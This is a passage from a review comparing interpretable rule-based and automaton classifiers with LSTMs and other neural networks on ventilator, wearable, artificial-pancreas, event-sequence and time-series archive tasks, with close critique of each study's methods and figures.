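Studies of adults have produced mixed results on which kind of model is better. In *Let's get in sync*, Rietveld, van der Ster and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies of programs that detect mismatches between a patient's breathing and the ventilator. In one of these studies, Baedorf-Kassis and colleagues tried to detect reverse triggering, in which a machine breath sets off an effort by the patient. On 9,923 breaths from 13 patients, their rules had an F1 score of 0.78 and their convolutional network had 0.77. The network and one version of the rules also used the pressure in the patient's esophagus, which shows effort more directly than airflow does.

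An LSTM had a clearer advantage in *Detection of patient-ventilator asynchrony from mechanical ventilation waveforms*, by Zhang, Mao and colleagues. They trained models on 17 patients and tested them on 142, then swapped the two groups. According to Rietveld and colleagues, the LSTM detected ineffective efforts with at least 92% accuracy whichever group it was trained on, while the accuracy of a conventional machine-learning model fell as low as 71%. The rules' results depended heavily on thresholds set by hand. The two groups supplied more than 500,000 breaths, almost 200 times as many as the newborn study, so the LSTM had far more data to learn from.

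Oprea and colleagues cite a study with the opposite result. In *Patient-ventilator asynchrony classification in mechanically ventilated patients*, Ang, Chiew and colleagues (2024) classified seven kinds of mismatch between patient and ventilator, using rules about the loop that each breath forms when pressure is plotted against volume. The rules were 97.5% accurate and a convolutional network was 89.5% accurate. The network detected slightly more mismatches (98.3% against 96.6%) but wrongly flagged about 16% of normal breaths, compared with 2% for the rules.

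However, these scores come from the training dataset, so they are weak evidence about new patients. A network can usually fit its training data closely, so a training score below 90% may point to poor tuning or inconsistent labels. On 11 other patients, the two methods gave similar overall rates of mismatch but different rates of each kind in individual patients.

The source of the labels can change a score by more than most of these differences in accuracy. Better Care, a commercial rule-based program, flags an ineffective effort when the outflow differs from a standard curve by more than 42%. Its sensitivity was 92% against experts' labels, but only 65% in patients at another hospital, where researchers identified efforts from the electrical activity of the diaphragm.

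Rietveld and colleagues note that some of the efforts in the electrical recordings may have been interference. But experts who see only pressure and airflow can also miss real efforts. A network trained on their labels, or a rule with thresholds fitted to them, will tend to miss the same efforts and could still score well against those labels.

### Activity and seizures from wearable sensors

Networks given the full signal had a larger advantage on data from wristbands and ankle bands. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, trained an LSTM to tell from 30 seconds of heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature whether a person was lying down or stepping. They left out the movement sensor because it separates the two activities perfectly.

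The LSTM was compared with two models that received summaries of the signals. One was a small neural network that used the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each signal and was explained post hoc with SHAP. The other was a linear model that used averages of components with a recognised meaning, such as the heart rate relative to the training average or the rise in skin temperature.

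For a second task, they used recordings from 37 epilepsy patients that contained 61 tonic-clonic (convulsive) seizures. They included the movement sensor and replaced the LSTM with a transformer.

| Input | Model | Accuracy, activity | Accuracy, seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full signals | LSTM for activity, transformer for seizures | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Four summary numbers per signal | Small neural network | 95.4% | 82.6% |
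| Averages of named components | Linear model | 81.1% | 63.6% |

The linear model is interpretable by design, but the small neural network is a black box with readable inputs. The 3.6-point gap between the small network and the LSTM suggests that the LSTM used information in the full signals that the four summary numbers omit, although the networks also differ in design. The gap does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using rules, because none of these models is a rule list or a decision tree.

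The linear model is also a poor substitute for a rule-based model. It receives only averages, and it cannot represent a threshold or a condition such as a high heart rate combined with strong movement. A shallow tree on the summary numbers could represent both, but Kuschel and colleagues did not test one. Their results still show that a simple model with readable inputs can be far less accurate than a network if those inputs are crude. On seizures, where guessing would be right half the time, the linear model was right only 63.6% of the time.

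The activity test had only 420 recordings from 14 people, so the LSTM made about 4 mistakes, the small network about 19 and the linear model about 79. Kuschel and colleagues tested each model on people it had not trained on, which is a strength of the design. But they also used the test recordings to decide when to stop training the LSTM and which of five trained versions to keep, which raises its score by an unknown amount. They describe doing this only for the networks that read the full signals, so the gaps in the table may be too large.

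The seizure figures also differ between sections of the paper. The results section lists 87.8% for the transformer and 82.6% for the small network, while the discussion lists 87.4% and 83.4%. The gap is therefore either 5.2 or 4.0 percentage points.

The researchers matched each seizure recording with a seizure-free one of equal length from the same patient, but in daily life almost every minute is free of seizures. Neither figure therefore predicts how the detector would perform in everyday use. A detector that wrongly flagged 12% of seizure-free minutes would raise more than 170 false alarms a day.

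Kuschel and colleagues see their results as evidence of a trade-off between accurate models and readable features. They propose avoiding it by keeping the network and explaining it afterwards. Their method splits each signal into named components that add up to the original, then removes as many as it can without changing the network's output by more than a small amount. For the activity task, removing the most important component changed 51.2% of the LSTM's predictions, while removing the components marked as unimportant changed 0.2%.

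The explanations indicate that the LSTM relied mainly on the average heart rate, which is useful for checking whether it uses a sensible signal. Unlike a rule, however, they do not show the heart rate at which the LSTM changes its answer, or how that threshold shifts with skin conductance.

### Monitors for an artificial pancreas

Temporal-logic rules outperformed an LSTM in a simulation study of the artificial pancreas. This device measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. A software fault or an attack can make it deliver a dangerous dose. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) built monitors that check each insulin command and predict whether it will lead to dangerously high or low glucose.

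Their main monitor has twelve temporal-logic formulas. Under one of them, the controller must not reduce the insulin when glucose is above its target and rising while the insulin still active in the body is below a threshold and falling. The researchers wrote the formulas from medical knowledge, and an optimisation program learned the thresholds for each patient from simulated faults. The only temporal operator in the formulas is "always", and most of the information about time comes from the rates of change of glucose and insulin.

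The monitors were tested in 17,640 simulations of about 12 hours each, using 20 patient profiles and two patient simulators. The LSTM received the last 30 minutes of data, and a decision tree received only the current state and the insulin command.

| Monitor | F1, Glucosym simulator | F1, UVA-Padova simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-logic rules with learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LSTM | 0.88 | 0.94 |
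| The same rules without learned thresholds | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Learning the thresholds raised the rules' F1 score by 0.13 on one simulator and 0.11 on the other, which moved them from behind the LSTM to ahead of it. The decision tree also uses if-then conditions, but it was far less accurate than the LSTM on the UVA-Padova simulator. A comparison with the tree as the only rule-based model would therefore have favored the LSTM on that data.

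The monitors also differed in how well they prevented harm. When a monitor raised an alarm, a fixed procedure either stopped the insulin or delivered the maximum dose. With the learned rules, this procedure prevented 54.0% of the hazards and caused 8 new ones. With the decision tree, it prevented 40.3% and caused 227 new ones, because the tree raised so many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues did not include the LSTM in this test.

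Much of the rules' success depended on fitting the thresholds to each patient. In a test on three patients, the rules had F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.97 with personal thresholds, but only 0.78 to 0.84 with thresholds learned from other patients. A new user would therefore need to collect data or have a good simulation of their own body before the rules reached full accuracy. The training and test simulations also contained the same kinds of faults, and real faults may be less predictable.

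An LSTM scored higher than rules in a later test by some of the same researchers. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) reported F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.56 for rules and 0.93 and 0.95 for an LSTM on the same two simulators. The 2022 rules describe situations similar to those in the 2021 rules but leave out the learned limits on active insulin. The result is therefore consistent with the 2021 study, in which the LSTM scored higher than rules without learned thresholds but lower than rules with them. However, rules without learned thresholds scored 0.84 and 0.87 in 2021, so the experiments probably differed in other ways as well.

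*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) moved from predicting hazards to choosing the insulin dose that would prevent them. In reruns of 6,545 simulations that had ended in dangerous glucose levels, rules alone prevented 50.9% of the hazards, an LSTM-based system 52.7%, and a combination of the two 92.8%. The rules could recommend more insulin but not calculate how much, while the LSTM-based system calculated doses that sometimes broke the medical rules.

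The near tie between rules and learning depends on which learned system is used. Another system without medical rules calculated the insulin dose directly from the sensor readings and prevented 85.4% of the hazards. Preventing hazards is also harder for rules than classification is, because a correct label such as "too little insulin" is not enough to treat the patient.

### Evidence from single tasks

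The tree for newborns' breaths shows that a readable model need not be much less accurate than an LSTM on raw sensor signals. But each of these studies covers only one or two tasks, so we can't tell from them how often such a tree exists. Rules are most likely to do well when clinicians already know the pattern, as they do for newborns' breaths.

A comparison also has to change one thing at a time to show why models perform differently. In the newborn study, Oprea and colleagues changed both the input and the model, giving the tree two numbers and the LSTM the whole breath. They could have separated the effects of input and model by also training a black-box model on the same two numbers, but they did not. Studies of sleep and heart signals, however, have varied the features.

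The 2021 insulin study comes closest to such a controlled comparison, because two of its monitors use the same formulas and differ only in whether their thresholds were learned from data. On both simulators, learning the thresholds improved the rules by more than the gap that remained between them and the LSTM.

### Use in patient care

None of the main studies tested its models in patient care. Oprea and colleagues and Kuschel and colleagues used existing recordings. Zhou and colleagues considered it too dangerous to test their hazard prevention on real patients, and used real patients' data only to check glucose predictions. Oprea and colleagues have not tested whether clinicians understand the tree, though they propose such a study.

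Some other ventilator programs have come closer to routine use. Of the 19 studies that Rietveld and colleagues reviewed, 16 concerned programs still in development or validation. They also describe three licensed programs and identify none of them as a neural network. Better Care uses rules and now connects to intensive-care systems. Another uses a random forest. The third compares new breaths with similar earlier ones, and researchers have applied it in 14 hospitals.

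A study in the ISRCTN register of clinical studies is designed to use a two-layer LSTM to detect mismatches in adults on ventilators and to follow the patients for 28 days. Because the study is observational, it can examine whether the detected mismatches are associated with worse outcomes, but not whether acting on the LSTM's alarms would help patients.

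## Comparisons on sequences of events

Many sequences are lists of discrete events, such as the steps of a permit application or the system calls of a phone app. Rules can test these events and their order directly, without first converting a continuous signal into features. In one study of six event datasets, small automata came within a percentage point of an LSTM's accuracy on three and were 6 to 10 points less accurate on the other three.

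### How DISC builds an automaton

The small automata come from DISC (Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Sequence Classification), a method by Shvo and colleagues. For each class, DISC learns a DFA that should accept the sequences of that class and reject all others.

The method starts by merging the training sequences into a prefix tree, in which sequences with the same beginning share a path. Suppose the training data are B and AA, which belong to the class, and AB, which does not. The tree then has five nodes: an empty start, A, B, AA and AB. Each node records how many positive and negative sequences reach it. Node A, for example, has one positive (AA) and one negative (AB).

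An integer program (an optimisation problem with whole-number choices) then assigns an automaton state to each node. Two nodes with the same state must move to the same new state on the same next symbol, because otherwise the result would not be a DFA. Assigning an accepting state to a node adds a penalty of 1 for every negative sequence that passes through the node, and assigning any other state adds a penalty of 1 for every positive one. DISC divides each penalty by the length of the sequence so that long sequences do not dominate. The penalties also apply at nodes in the middle of a sequence, so the program favors automata that reach the right answer early.

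In the example, an automaton with a single accepting state costs 3, because AB passes through three nodes. An automaton with two states can label all three sequences correctly by accepting whenever the number of As so far is even. It costs only 2, but three sequences are poor evidence for a rule about even numbers. To limit such overfitting, DISC minimises

errors + λₑ × (transitions between different states) + λₜ × (nodes outside absorbing states)

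An absorbing state is one that the automaton never leaves after entering it, so the last term favors automata whose answer stops changing. The even-number automaton needs two transitions between different states, one out of each state when it reads an A. If we ignore the last term, its objective value exceeds 3 when λₑ is above 0.5, and DISC then chooses the automaton that accepts everything.

Shvo and colleagues allowed at most five states per automaton on two datasets and ten on the other four. With unlimited time, the solver would find the automaton that minimizes the objective function, but they stopped it after 15 minutes per automaton.

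Several automata may accept the same sequence, or none may. DISC therefore gives each class a score:

(share of the data in the class) × (probability of the automaton's answer for this class) / (probability of that answer for other classes)

Suppose 20% of sequences belong to class X, and the automaton for X accepts 80% of them and 10% of all others. If this automaton accepts a new sequence, X scores 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 1.6. If the only other classes score 0.1 and 0.125, dividing 1.6 by the total of 1.825 gives X a probability of 88%. The formula assumes that the automata's outputs are independent given the true class, which may not hold for similar classes.

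A single automaton is easy to follow, but the whole classifier can be large. For a dataset with 11 classes, the automata averaged 8.8 states and 37 transitions between different states, or about 97 states and 409 such transitions in total.

### DISC and the LSTM on six datasets

Shvo and colleagues used six datasets. In ALFRED, a planning program carried out household tasks in a virtual home, and the classifier had to identify the type of task. The StarCraft data come from games between 11 kinds of scripted player. In Crystal Island, an educational game, the label is the student's next goal. MIT-AR contains readings from sensors on drawers, refrigerators and other objects in a real home, with 14 daily activities as labels. The last two datasets list the system calls that malware made on an Android phone after a system event, and the label is the malware family.

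They compared DISC with an LSTM and with a second automaton method, which minimises training errors first and the number of states second. The table gives accuracy on full sequences, averaged over 30 runs.

| Dataset | Sequences | Average length | DISC | LSTM | Larger automata | States per automaton, DISC / larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | 2,520 | 7.5 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 5 / 27 |
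| StarCraft | 3,872 | 14.8 | 43% | 44% | 38% | 9 / 170 |
| MIT-AR | 283 | 9.3 | 57% | 56% | 36% | 3 / 18 |
| Crystal Island | 893 | 52.9 | 78% | 87% | 46% | 4 / 167 |
| BootCompleted (malware) | 477 | 206.0 | 59% | 65% | 69% | 10 / 321 |
| BatteryLow (malware) | 283 | 216.2 | 60% | 70% | 73% | 9 / 325 |

DISC and the LSTM were almost equally accurate on the three datasets with short sequences, and the LSTM was more accurate on the three with long ones. Longer sequences may require more memory than five or ten states provide. They also make the integer program larger. BootCompleted contains nearly 100,000 events, so the solver may have run out of time before finding the best ten-state automaton.

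Two of the near ties are weak evidence about how rules compare with LSTMs. ALFRED is so regular that a simple probabilistic model using only pairs of neighboring events was 94% accurate. On MIT-AR, a model that used only how often each sensor fired, and not the order, reached 66%, well above both DISC and the LSTM. MIT-AR has only 283 sequences for 14 activities, or about 20 per activity, which is probably too few for either method to learn much about order.

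The LSTM was small, with two layers of 25 or 50 units. Shvo and colleagues selected its settings on held-out data for every dataset except MIT-AR, where they tuned it by hand. They trained both the LSTM and DISC to be accurate after every event, so neither was trained specifically for full sequences. They describe DISC's performance as similar to the LSTM's and claim no advantage in accuracy.

### Why larger automata did better on malware

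The second method produces something close to a lookup table of how the training sequences begin. It follows each path through the tree until either all or none of the remaining training sequences belong to the class. Nearly every node before that point gets its own state, which stores the share of the node's training sequences that belong to the class.

Such a table works when new sequences begin like training sequences. Programs from the same malware family often share code, so they probably make many of the same calls in the same order. The larger automata were 4 and 3 percentage points more accurate than the LSTM on the two malware datasets. Students exploring a game rarely repeat one another's steps, and a single detour can lead to a path that never occurred in training. The same method was only 46% accurate on Crystal Island and 36% on MIT-AR, which Shvo and colleagues attribute to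 overfitting.

DISC's penalties helped on noisy data but may have removed useful detail from the malware automata. In earlier trials on malware, Shvo and colleagues found that a limit of ten states worked better than a limit of five, so raising it further might also have helped.

A DFA can therefore be more accurate than an LSTM on these calls, but one with more than 300 states is hard to read. Among automata small enough to read, the accuracy gap was 6 to 10 points. Picking the better automaton method for each of the six datasets would give an average accuracy of 69.8%, compared with 70.2% for the LSTM and 66.0% for DISC alone. The 69.8% is slightly optimistic because the choice of method is based on the test results.

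### Deciding before the sequence ends

An early warning is often more useful than a late one, so another test gave 1 − t/40 points for a correct answer after t events. This is 0.75 points after ten events and zero after 40. The LSTM averaged 0.855 points on ALFRED, 0.341 on StarCraft and 0.218 on BootCompleted. DISC averaged 0.840, 0.337 and 0.203, respectively.

The gap on BootCompleted is small partly because answers earned points only within the first 39 events, so any advantage of the LSTM later in the sequence did not affect the scores. The test also let each classifier use its later confidence levels to choose the best moment to answer. A real monitor would have to decide when to stop without that information, and either method might do worse.

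Automata have an advantage when someone wants to question a decision, because software can search for the smallest change to a sequence that would reverse it. For one malware family, DISC's automaton rejected a sequence but would have accepted it if the call *getuid32* had occurred instead of *writev*. Software can also prove statements about every sequence an automaton accepts. One Crystal Island automaton, for the goal of talking to a character named Ford, accepts a sequence only if the student talks to Ford or enters the sitting area. This makes it easy to see that the automaton relies partly on an event that nearly gives away the label.

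### Business and hospital records

Stevens and De Smedt compared seven models on 13 tasks of predicting a case's outcome from its first events. Four tasks use treatment records from a Dutch gynecology department, and five use building permits from five municipalities. Three concern patients with symptoms of sepsis, and one concerns a manufacturing process.

The model closest to a rule list is a generalized linear rule model. It creates yes-or-no rules, gives each a weight and adds the weights, as logistic regression does with ordinary features. The table shows average AUROCs for five of the seven models, recalculated from the published results for each task.

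| Tasks | Weighted rules | LSTM | Convolutional network | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treatment (4) | 92.0 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Building permits (5) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 92.7 |
| Sepsis (3) | 61.6 | 69.1 | 65.8 | 73.6 | 66.2 |
| Manufacturing (1) | 59.0 | 60.6 | 69.5 | 59.0 | 75.9 |
| All 13 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 85.9 |

The weighted rules have a slightly higher average AUROC than either network, yet Stevens and De Smedt rank them last. They say they rank the models by average AUROC, but their order instead matches the one obtained by ranking the seven models on each task and averaging the ranks. The weighted rules have the worst average rank (5.8), followed by the convolutional network (5.4) and the LSTM (4.8). Logistic regression has the best (2.6).

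The two calculations disagree because the weighted rules led by a wide margin on a few tasks and trailed by smaller margins on many. They scored below the LSTM on nine of the 13 tasks, and the median difference was 1.5 points in the LSTM's favor. But they were 11 to 19 points ahead on three of the hospital-treatment tasks. Those three tasks use records from the same department with different labels, so they are not independent evidence. Which model looks better depends on whether the typical task or the average score matters more, and neither figure supports a general advantage for rules or LSTMs.

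Logistic regression's lead also depends mostly on one sepsis task, where the seven models had an average AUROC of 46, worse than guessing, and the random forest scored only 32. Without that task, logistic regression, XGBoost and the random forest would all average between 89.8 and 89.9. The weighted rules would average 84.7, the LSTM 83.5 and the convolutional network 83.7.

Logistic regression and the weighted rules used the same table of features, so comparing them shows more clearly how much accuracy is lost by using rules. The weighted rules scored lower on 12 of the 13 tasks, by 5.2 points on average, and better features cannot explain this difference. The weighted models may have used too few rules, which can also lower AUROC through ties.

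### Why the networks scored low

Stevens and De Smedt suggest that cutting the sequences hurt the networks. They set limits of 13 to 40 events per case, although some hospital cases had more than 1,800, and LSTMs are designed to use distant events. However, on two of the three tasks where the LSTM was furthest behind the weighted rules, the median cases had 21 and 25 events and the limits were 31 and 36, so more than half the cases were not cut. Cutting might still have mattered for the longest cases.

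Stevens and De Smedt's other explanation is that only the simpler models received summaries such as activity counts. They point to an earlier benchmark by Kratsch and colleagues, in which networks generally beat simpler models that lacked these summaries. The two studies also used different datasets, so the comparison suggests that summaries help but doesn't show how much. A direct test would give the networks the same summaries or remove them from logistic regression.

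### Labels that come from temporal logic

Temporal-logic rules define the labels in nine of the 13 tasks. In the permit data, a case follows the rule if "send confirmation receipt" is always followed by "retrieve missing data". With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the formula is

G(receipt → F retrieval)

A DFA with two states can check this rule on a complete case, because it only has to track whether any receipt still lacks a later retrieval. If the models received complete cases, a short rule could therefore be right every time, and an LSTM could at best match it.

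However, the models saw only the beginning of each case, so they had to predict whether a retrieval would follow. Predicting a label may require a complex rule even if its definition is simple. For example, a clerk's workload or the type of permit might affect whether the retrieval happens, even though neither appears in the formula that defines the label.

Activity counts also capture part of this label without any temporal logic. A case that contains a receipt but no retrieval breaks the rule so far. Counts fail only when both activities occur and their order matters. This may help explain why logistic regression did well on the permits, with an average AUROC of 94.5.

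Only the two networks read the events in order. The weighted rules could not include a condition such as "retrieval follows receipt". The study therefore tests rules on summaries of events and does not show whether an automaton or a temporal-logic formula would have done better.

### A convolutional network made of rules

A neural network can also learn rules about order if its weights represent logical choices. In *Neural-based classification rule learning for sequential data*, Collery, Bonnard and colleagues (2023) built such a network, which slides a small set of rules along a sequence, much as a TCN slides its filters. Every output is true or false, and a person can read the trained network as an if-then rule.

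Each weight is 0 or 1 and determines whether a condition is part of the rule. The network computes "or" as the smaller of 1 and the number of selected conditions that are true. It computes "and" as

1 − min(number of selected conditions that are false, 1)

If a rule requires B at one step and D at the next, the result is 1 only when both conditions are true. A final layer selects the positions where the rule applies. If it selects every position, the rule means "B followed by D anywhere in the sequence". If it selects one position, the rule applies only there.

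Training cannot adjust weights of exactly 0 or 1 in small steps, so the network uses values in between and rounds them at the end. Collery and colleagues also penalise rules with many conditions and gradually remove weak weights. They tried a recurrent version, but it learned only short-term patterns.

One experiment tested whether training finds a known rule, using generated sequences of 4 to 14 letters. One label depended on whether B was followed by D anywhere in the sequence. With equal numbers of positive and negative sequences, the version of the model that looks for patterns anywhere found a perfect rule with two conditions. The version for fixed positions also reached 100% accuracy, but with a window of six letters and no removal of weights, it needed about 123 conditions on average because its rule language did not suit the pattern.

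Accuracy on these balanced datasets may be too high because Collery and colleagues enlarged the rarer class by resampling before they split the data. If they copied sequences, the same sequence could appear in both the training and test sets.

The method failed when positives were very rare. In one unbalanced dataset, a sequence was positive if A and C occurred at two particular positions, which was true of only 1.5% of sequences. Every version learned to label every sequence negative. The network could express the correct rule, so approximation error was not the problem. With 1,000 sequences, there were only about nine positive training examples. The researchers also kept the network with the highest validation accuracy, and labeling every sequence negative is 98.5% accurate.

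Their real dataset contains 949 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The task is to separate the peptides labelled "inactive-virtual" from the rest, and always predicting "inactive-virtual" would be right 79% of the time. The table compares three versions, with results averaged over ten runs.

| Where the pattern applies | Window | Removal of weights | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Conditions |
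|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 3 | From the start | 85.3% | 67.3% | 19 |
| Anywhere | 6 | After 30 rounds of training | 91.0% | 82.0% | 97 |
| Fixed positions | 6 | None | 92.1% | 83.5% | about 3,900 |

The best accuracy is about the same as the 92% that Collery and colleagues cite for kernel methods, which classify sequences by their similarity to one another. But the rule with 97 conditions is already hard to read, and the shortest version's balanced accuracy is almost 15 points lower. Its results also varied widely between runs, so a favorable starting point might produce a better short rule.

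Collery and colleagues did not test an LSTM or any other black-box network. They say that any such network would reach 100% accuracy but give no results to support this. The assumption is doubtful even for simple patterns, since the LSTMs trained by Butoi and colleagues averaged only 90% on odd and even counts. The peptide results therefore do not measure the accuracy gap between these rules and an LSTM.

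### Finding car and mouse movements from a few examples

Rules have an advantage if someone can label only a few dozen examples and knows which conditions might matter. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the paths of cars and mice in video. They first presented the method in 2023, so its comparison with neural networks is older than the 2026 date suggests.

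Their program, Quivr, learns queries from conditions such as "car A is in lane 1" or "the two cars are closer than θ". It can require conditions to hold together or one after another. A query for a car turning in behind another, for instance, is

(A in lane 1; anything; A in lane 2) ∧ (B in lane 2)

where a semicolon means "followed by". Unlike the conditions in DISC, these conditions can cover a whole stretch of time and include numerical thresholds.

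Quivr lists possible queries with the thresholds left blank, then searches for thresholds that fit the examples. Suppose a query requires a speed of at least θ₁ at the first step and at least θ₂ at the second. A positive example has speeds of 0.5 and 0.8, and a negative one has speeds of 0.9 and 0.6. The query accepts the positive example only if θ₁ is at most 0.5 and θ₂ is at most 0.8. The negative example then passes the first test, so the query rejects it only if θ₂ is above 0.6.

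If a pair of thresholds wrongly accepts the negative example, every lower pair does too, so Quivr can discard them all without trying each one. With a graphics processor, the search took less than five minutes per task on average, including 25 rounds of new labels.

Mell and colleagues started each of 17 tasks with two positive and ten negative examples. Quivr then selected more paths for labeling, those on which its remaining queries gave the most conflicting results. The table gives the average F1 score over all the tasks, calculated from the published scores.

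| Labelled examples | Quivr | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 22 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 37 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

With 37 labels, Quivr scored above 0.9 on 15 tasks. Its average score was 0.93 with well-chosen labels and 0.77 with randomly chosen ones. Randomly chosen labels worked much better on one task, the turn behind another car, scoring 0.78 against 0.18. The query for that task has four conditions, but Quivr searched only queries with up to three.

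The comparison favors Quivr in several ways. On 16 of the 17 tasks, the labels came from queries that the researchers had written in Quivr's own language. These labels contain no human inconsistency, and a query in that language can reproduce them exactly, although Quivr's length limit excluded most of the original queries from its search. Quivr could also use lanes drawn by hand on the traffic videos, whereas the networks received mainly positions and times.

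The LSTM was also at a disadvantage because Mell and colleagues first trained it to forecast paths, then froze it and fitted only a logistic regression to its internal values. Its score hardly changed between 12 and 37 labels, which suggests that these values lacked the right information. An LSTM trained fully on thousands of labelled paths might do much better, but they did not test one. Their results are good evidence for rules when labels are scarce and someone has already defined suitable conditions, but they do not show how the methods compare when labels are plentiful.

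The remaining task, detecting unusual ship movements, came with its own labels, although the data are synthetic. With 12 labels, the transformer scored 0.78, Quivr 0.68 and the LSTM 0.65. With 17 labels, Quivr scored 1.00, the transformer 0.77 and the LSTM 0.65.

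## Comparisons across time-series archives

The studies of sensor signals and event sequences covered at most 17 tasks each, usually chosen by the researchers themselves. Public archives allow a broader test because many research groups run their classifiers on the same datasets. In archive studies from 2025 and 2026, the more readable classifiers scored between 2 and 15 percentage points below the strongest black box in the same study. The smallest gap comes from a study that left out the strongest known methods.

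### The UCR and UEA archives

The most widely used archives come from the University of California, Riverside (UCR) and the University of East Anglia (UEA). In the UCR archive, every series records one quantity, such as the voltage of a heartbeat. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) write that Eamonn Keogh's group at Riverside released it in 2002 with 16 datasets, in response to poor experimental practices in the field. The archive grew to 85 datasets in 2015 and 128 in 2018. The UEA archive followed in 2018 with 30 datasets whose series record several quantities at once, such as the readings from each axis of a motion sensor. In 2026, Middlehurst and colleagues expanded it to 133 classification problems and renamed it Multiverse.

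Each dataset comes with a default split into training and test series. Many studies use only some of the datasets, and two averages are comparable only if they cover the same ones.

### Averages, ranks and wins

Studies usually summarize their results in a few numbers. Average accuracy gives every dataset equal weight. Average rank, used in the study of business and hospital records, is the mean of a classifier's positions across the datasets, where 1 is best. The number of wins is how many datasets a classifier comes first on. The measures disagree in this invented example.

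| Dataset | Rule list | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 85% |
| 3 | 81% | 80% |
| 4 | 50% | 69% |
| Average accuracy | 77% | 81% |
| Average rank | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Wins | 3 | 1 |

The rule list has the better rank because it leads narrowly on three datasets, and the network has the better average because it leads by 19 points on the fourth. Rank and average can also favor different classifiers in practice. In *CADENCE* (2026), a comparison on 109 UCR datasets, the classifier of that name averaged 88.64% and the convolutional method Hydra+MultiRocket averaged 88.18%, but Hydra+MultiRocket had the better average rank, 7.67 against 8.26.

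### An early claim to match the leaders

*Fast, Accurate and Interpretable Time Series Classification Through Randomization* (Cabello, Naghizade and colleagues, 2021) presented r-STSF, which seemed to show that an interpretable classifier could match the best black boxes. The method uses decision trees that check statistics calculated over fixed stretches of time. For example, a tree might identify a household appliance by its power use between 6:30 and 9:30.

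On 85 UCR datasets, r-STSF ranked sixth of 14 methods, not significantly below the leaders. It came first on an average accuracy weighted toward hard datasets. A dataset on which the best classifier reaches 60% counts 40 times as much as one on which the best reaches 99%. The weighting makes some sense because ranks can exaggerate trivial differences. On one simulated dataset, for example, r-STSF came 12th with 99.17% accuracy. On 43 newer datasets, it came second to ROCKET on both measures. ROCKET applies thousands of random convolutional filters and feeds the results to a linear classifier.

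The claim of interpretability is weaker than the claim of accuracy. By default, r-STSF combines 500 trees, ten times as many as in the forest that Breiman conceded doctors could not interpret, and some of its statistics come from transformed versions of the signal. A person can see which stretches of time mattered most but cannot follow a decision from start to finish. The study is therefore good evidence that simple features can support high accuracy, but it offers little evidence about small sets of rules.

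### STELLE and temporal-logic formulas

STELLE, by Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, compares each series with a fixed collection of temporal-logic formulas. The logic adds thresholds and time windows to operators such as "eventually" and "always". One formula from a dataset of hand gestures is

F₍₃₀,₄₀₎ (x₁ ≥ 2.156)

It means that signal x₁ reaches at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40.

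STELLE also measures robustness, which is how strongly a series satisfies a formula. For this formula, robustness is the highest value of x₁ in the window minus 2.156, so a peak of 2.5 gives +0.344 and a peak of 2.0 gives −0.156. STELLE then calculates how unusual that result would be in other classes. If their series have an average robustness of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then +0.344 is 4.2 standard deviations above average, which is strong evidence against those classes. STELLE multiplies these values by a measure of how well each formula matches the series and passes the products to a small neural network, which predicts the label.

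A program generates the formulas at random, limits their length and discards those that behave too much like formulas it already has.

Ferfoglia and colleagues tested STELLE on ten UEA datasets, the first ten alphabetically after excluding one that was too large. It averaged 64%, compared with 79% for HIVE-COTE 2.0, a large combination of classifiers. More than half of this gap comes from EthanolConcentration, where STELLE scored 32% against 79%, and Handwriting, where it scored 20% against 56%. STELLE beat HIVE-COTE 2.0 only on AtrialFibrillation, which has 15 training series and 15 test series. Ferfoglia and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as not substantial, which is hard to reconcile with a 15-point average gap.

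STELLE is also harder to read than its formulas alone, because its last step is a neural network. To explain a single decision, a program finds the formulas that most influenced the network, then simplifies them. For correct decisions on three datasets, these explanations averaged 4 to 9 symbols. The program also builds one formula per class from the training series and their true labels. These class formulas could serve as a rule-based model, but they accepted only 50% to 75% of the series they should have accepted. On the epilepsy dataset, they averaged 102 symbols.

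### Differentiable logic networks

A differentiable logic network learns by gradient descent, like an ordinary neural network, but the trained model is a set of thresholds and logic gates. Yue and Jha (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification*, first convert each series into a table of features, for example 40 that random forests select from more than 750. The first layer compares each feature with several learned thresholds. In later layers, each gate takes two inputs and applies one of the 16 possible yes-or-no operations, such as "and" or "or". The last layer counts how many of the selected gates are true for each class and predicts the class with the highest count.

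During training, each gate is a mixture of operations, much as Collery and colleagues' rule network uses values between 0 and 1 until training ends. The soft version of "a and b" is ab, and that of "a or b" is a + b − ab. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, these give 0.72 and 0.98. If the gate puts 70% of its weight on "and" and 30% on "or", it outputs 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.98 ≈ 0.80. After training, the program keeps only the operation and the two inputs with the largest weights, and software simplifies the resulting logic.

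Yue and Jha used 51 UCR datasets with at least 100 training series each. The table shows average balanced accuracy over those datasets. Every model in it used the same 40 features, and the researchers trained each one ten times.

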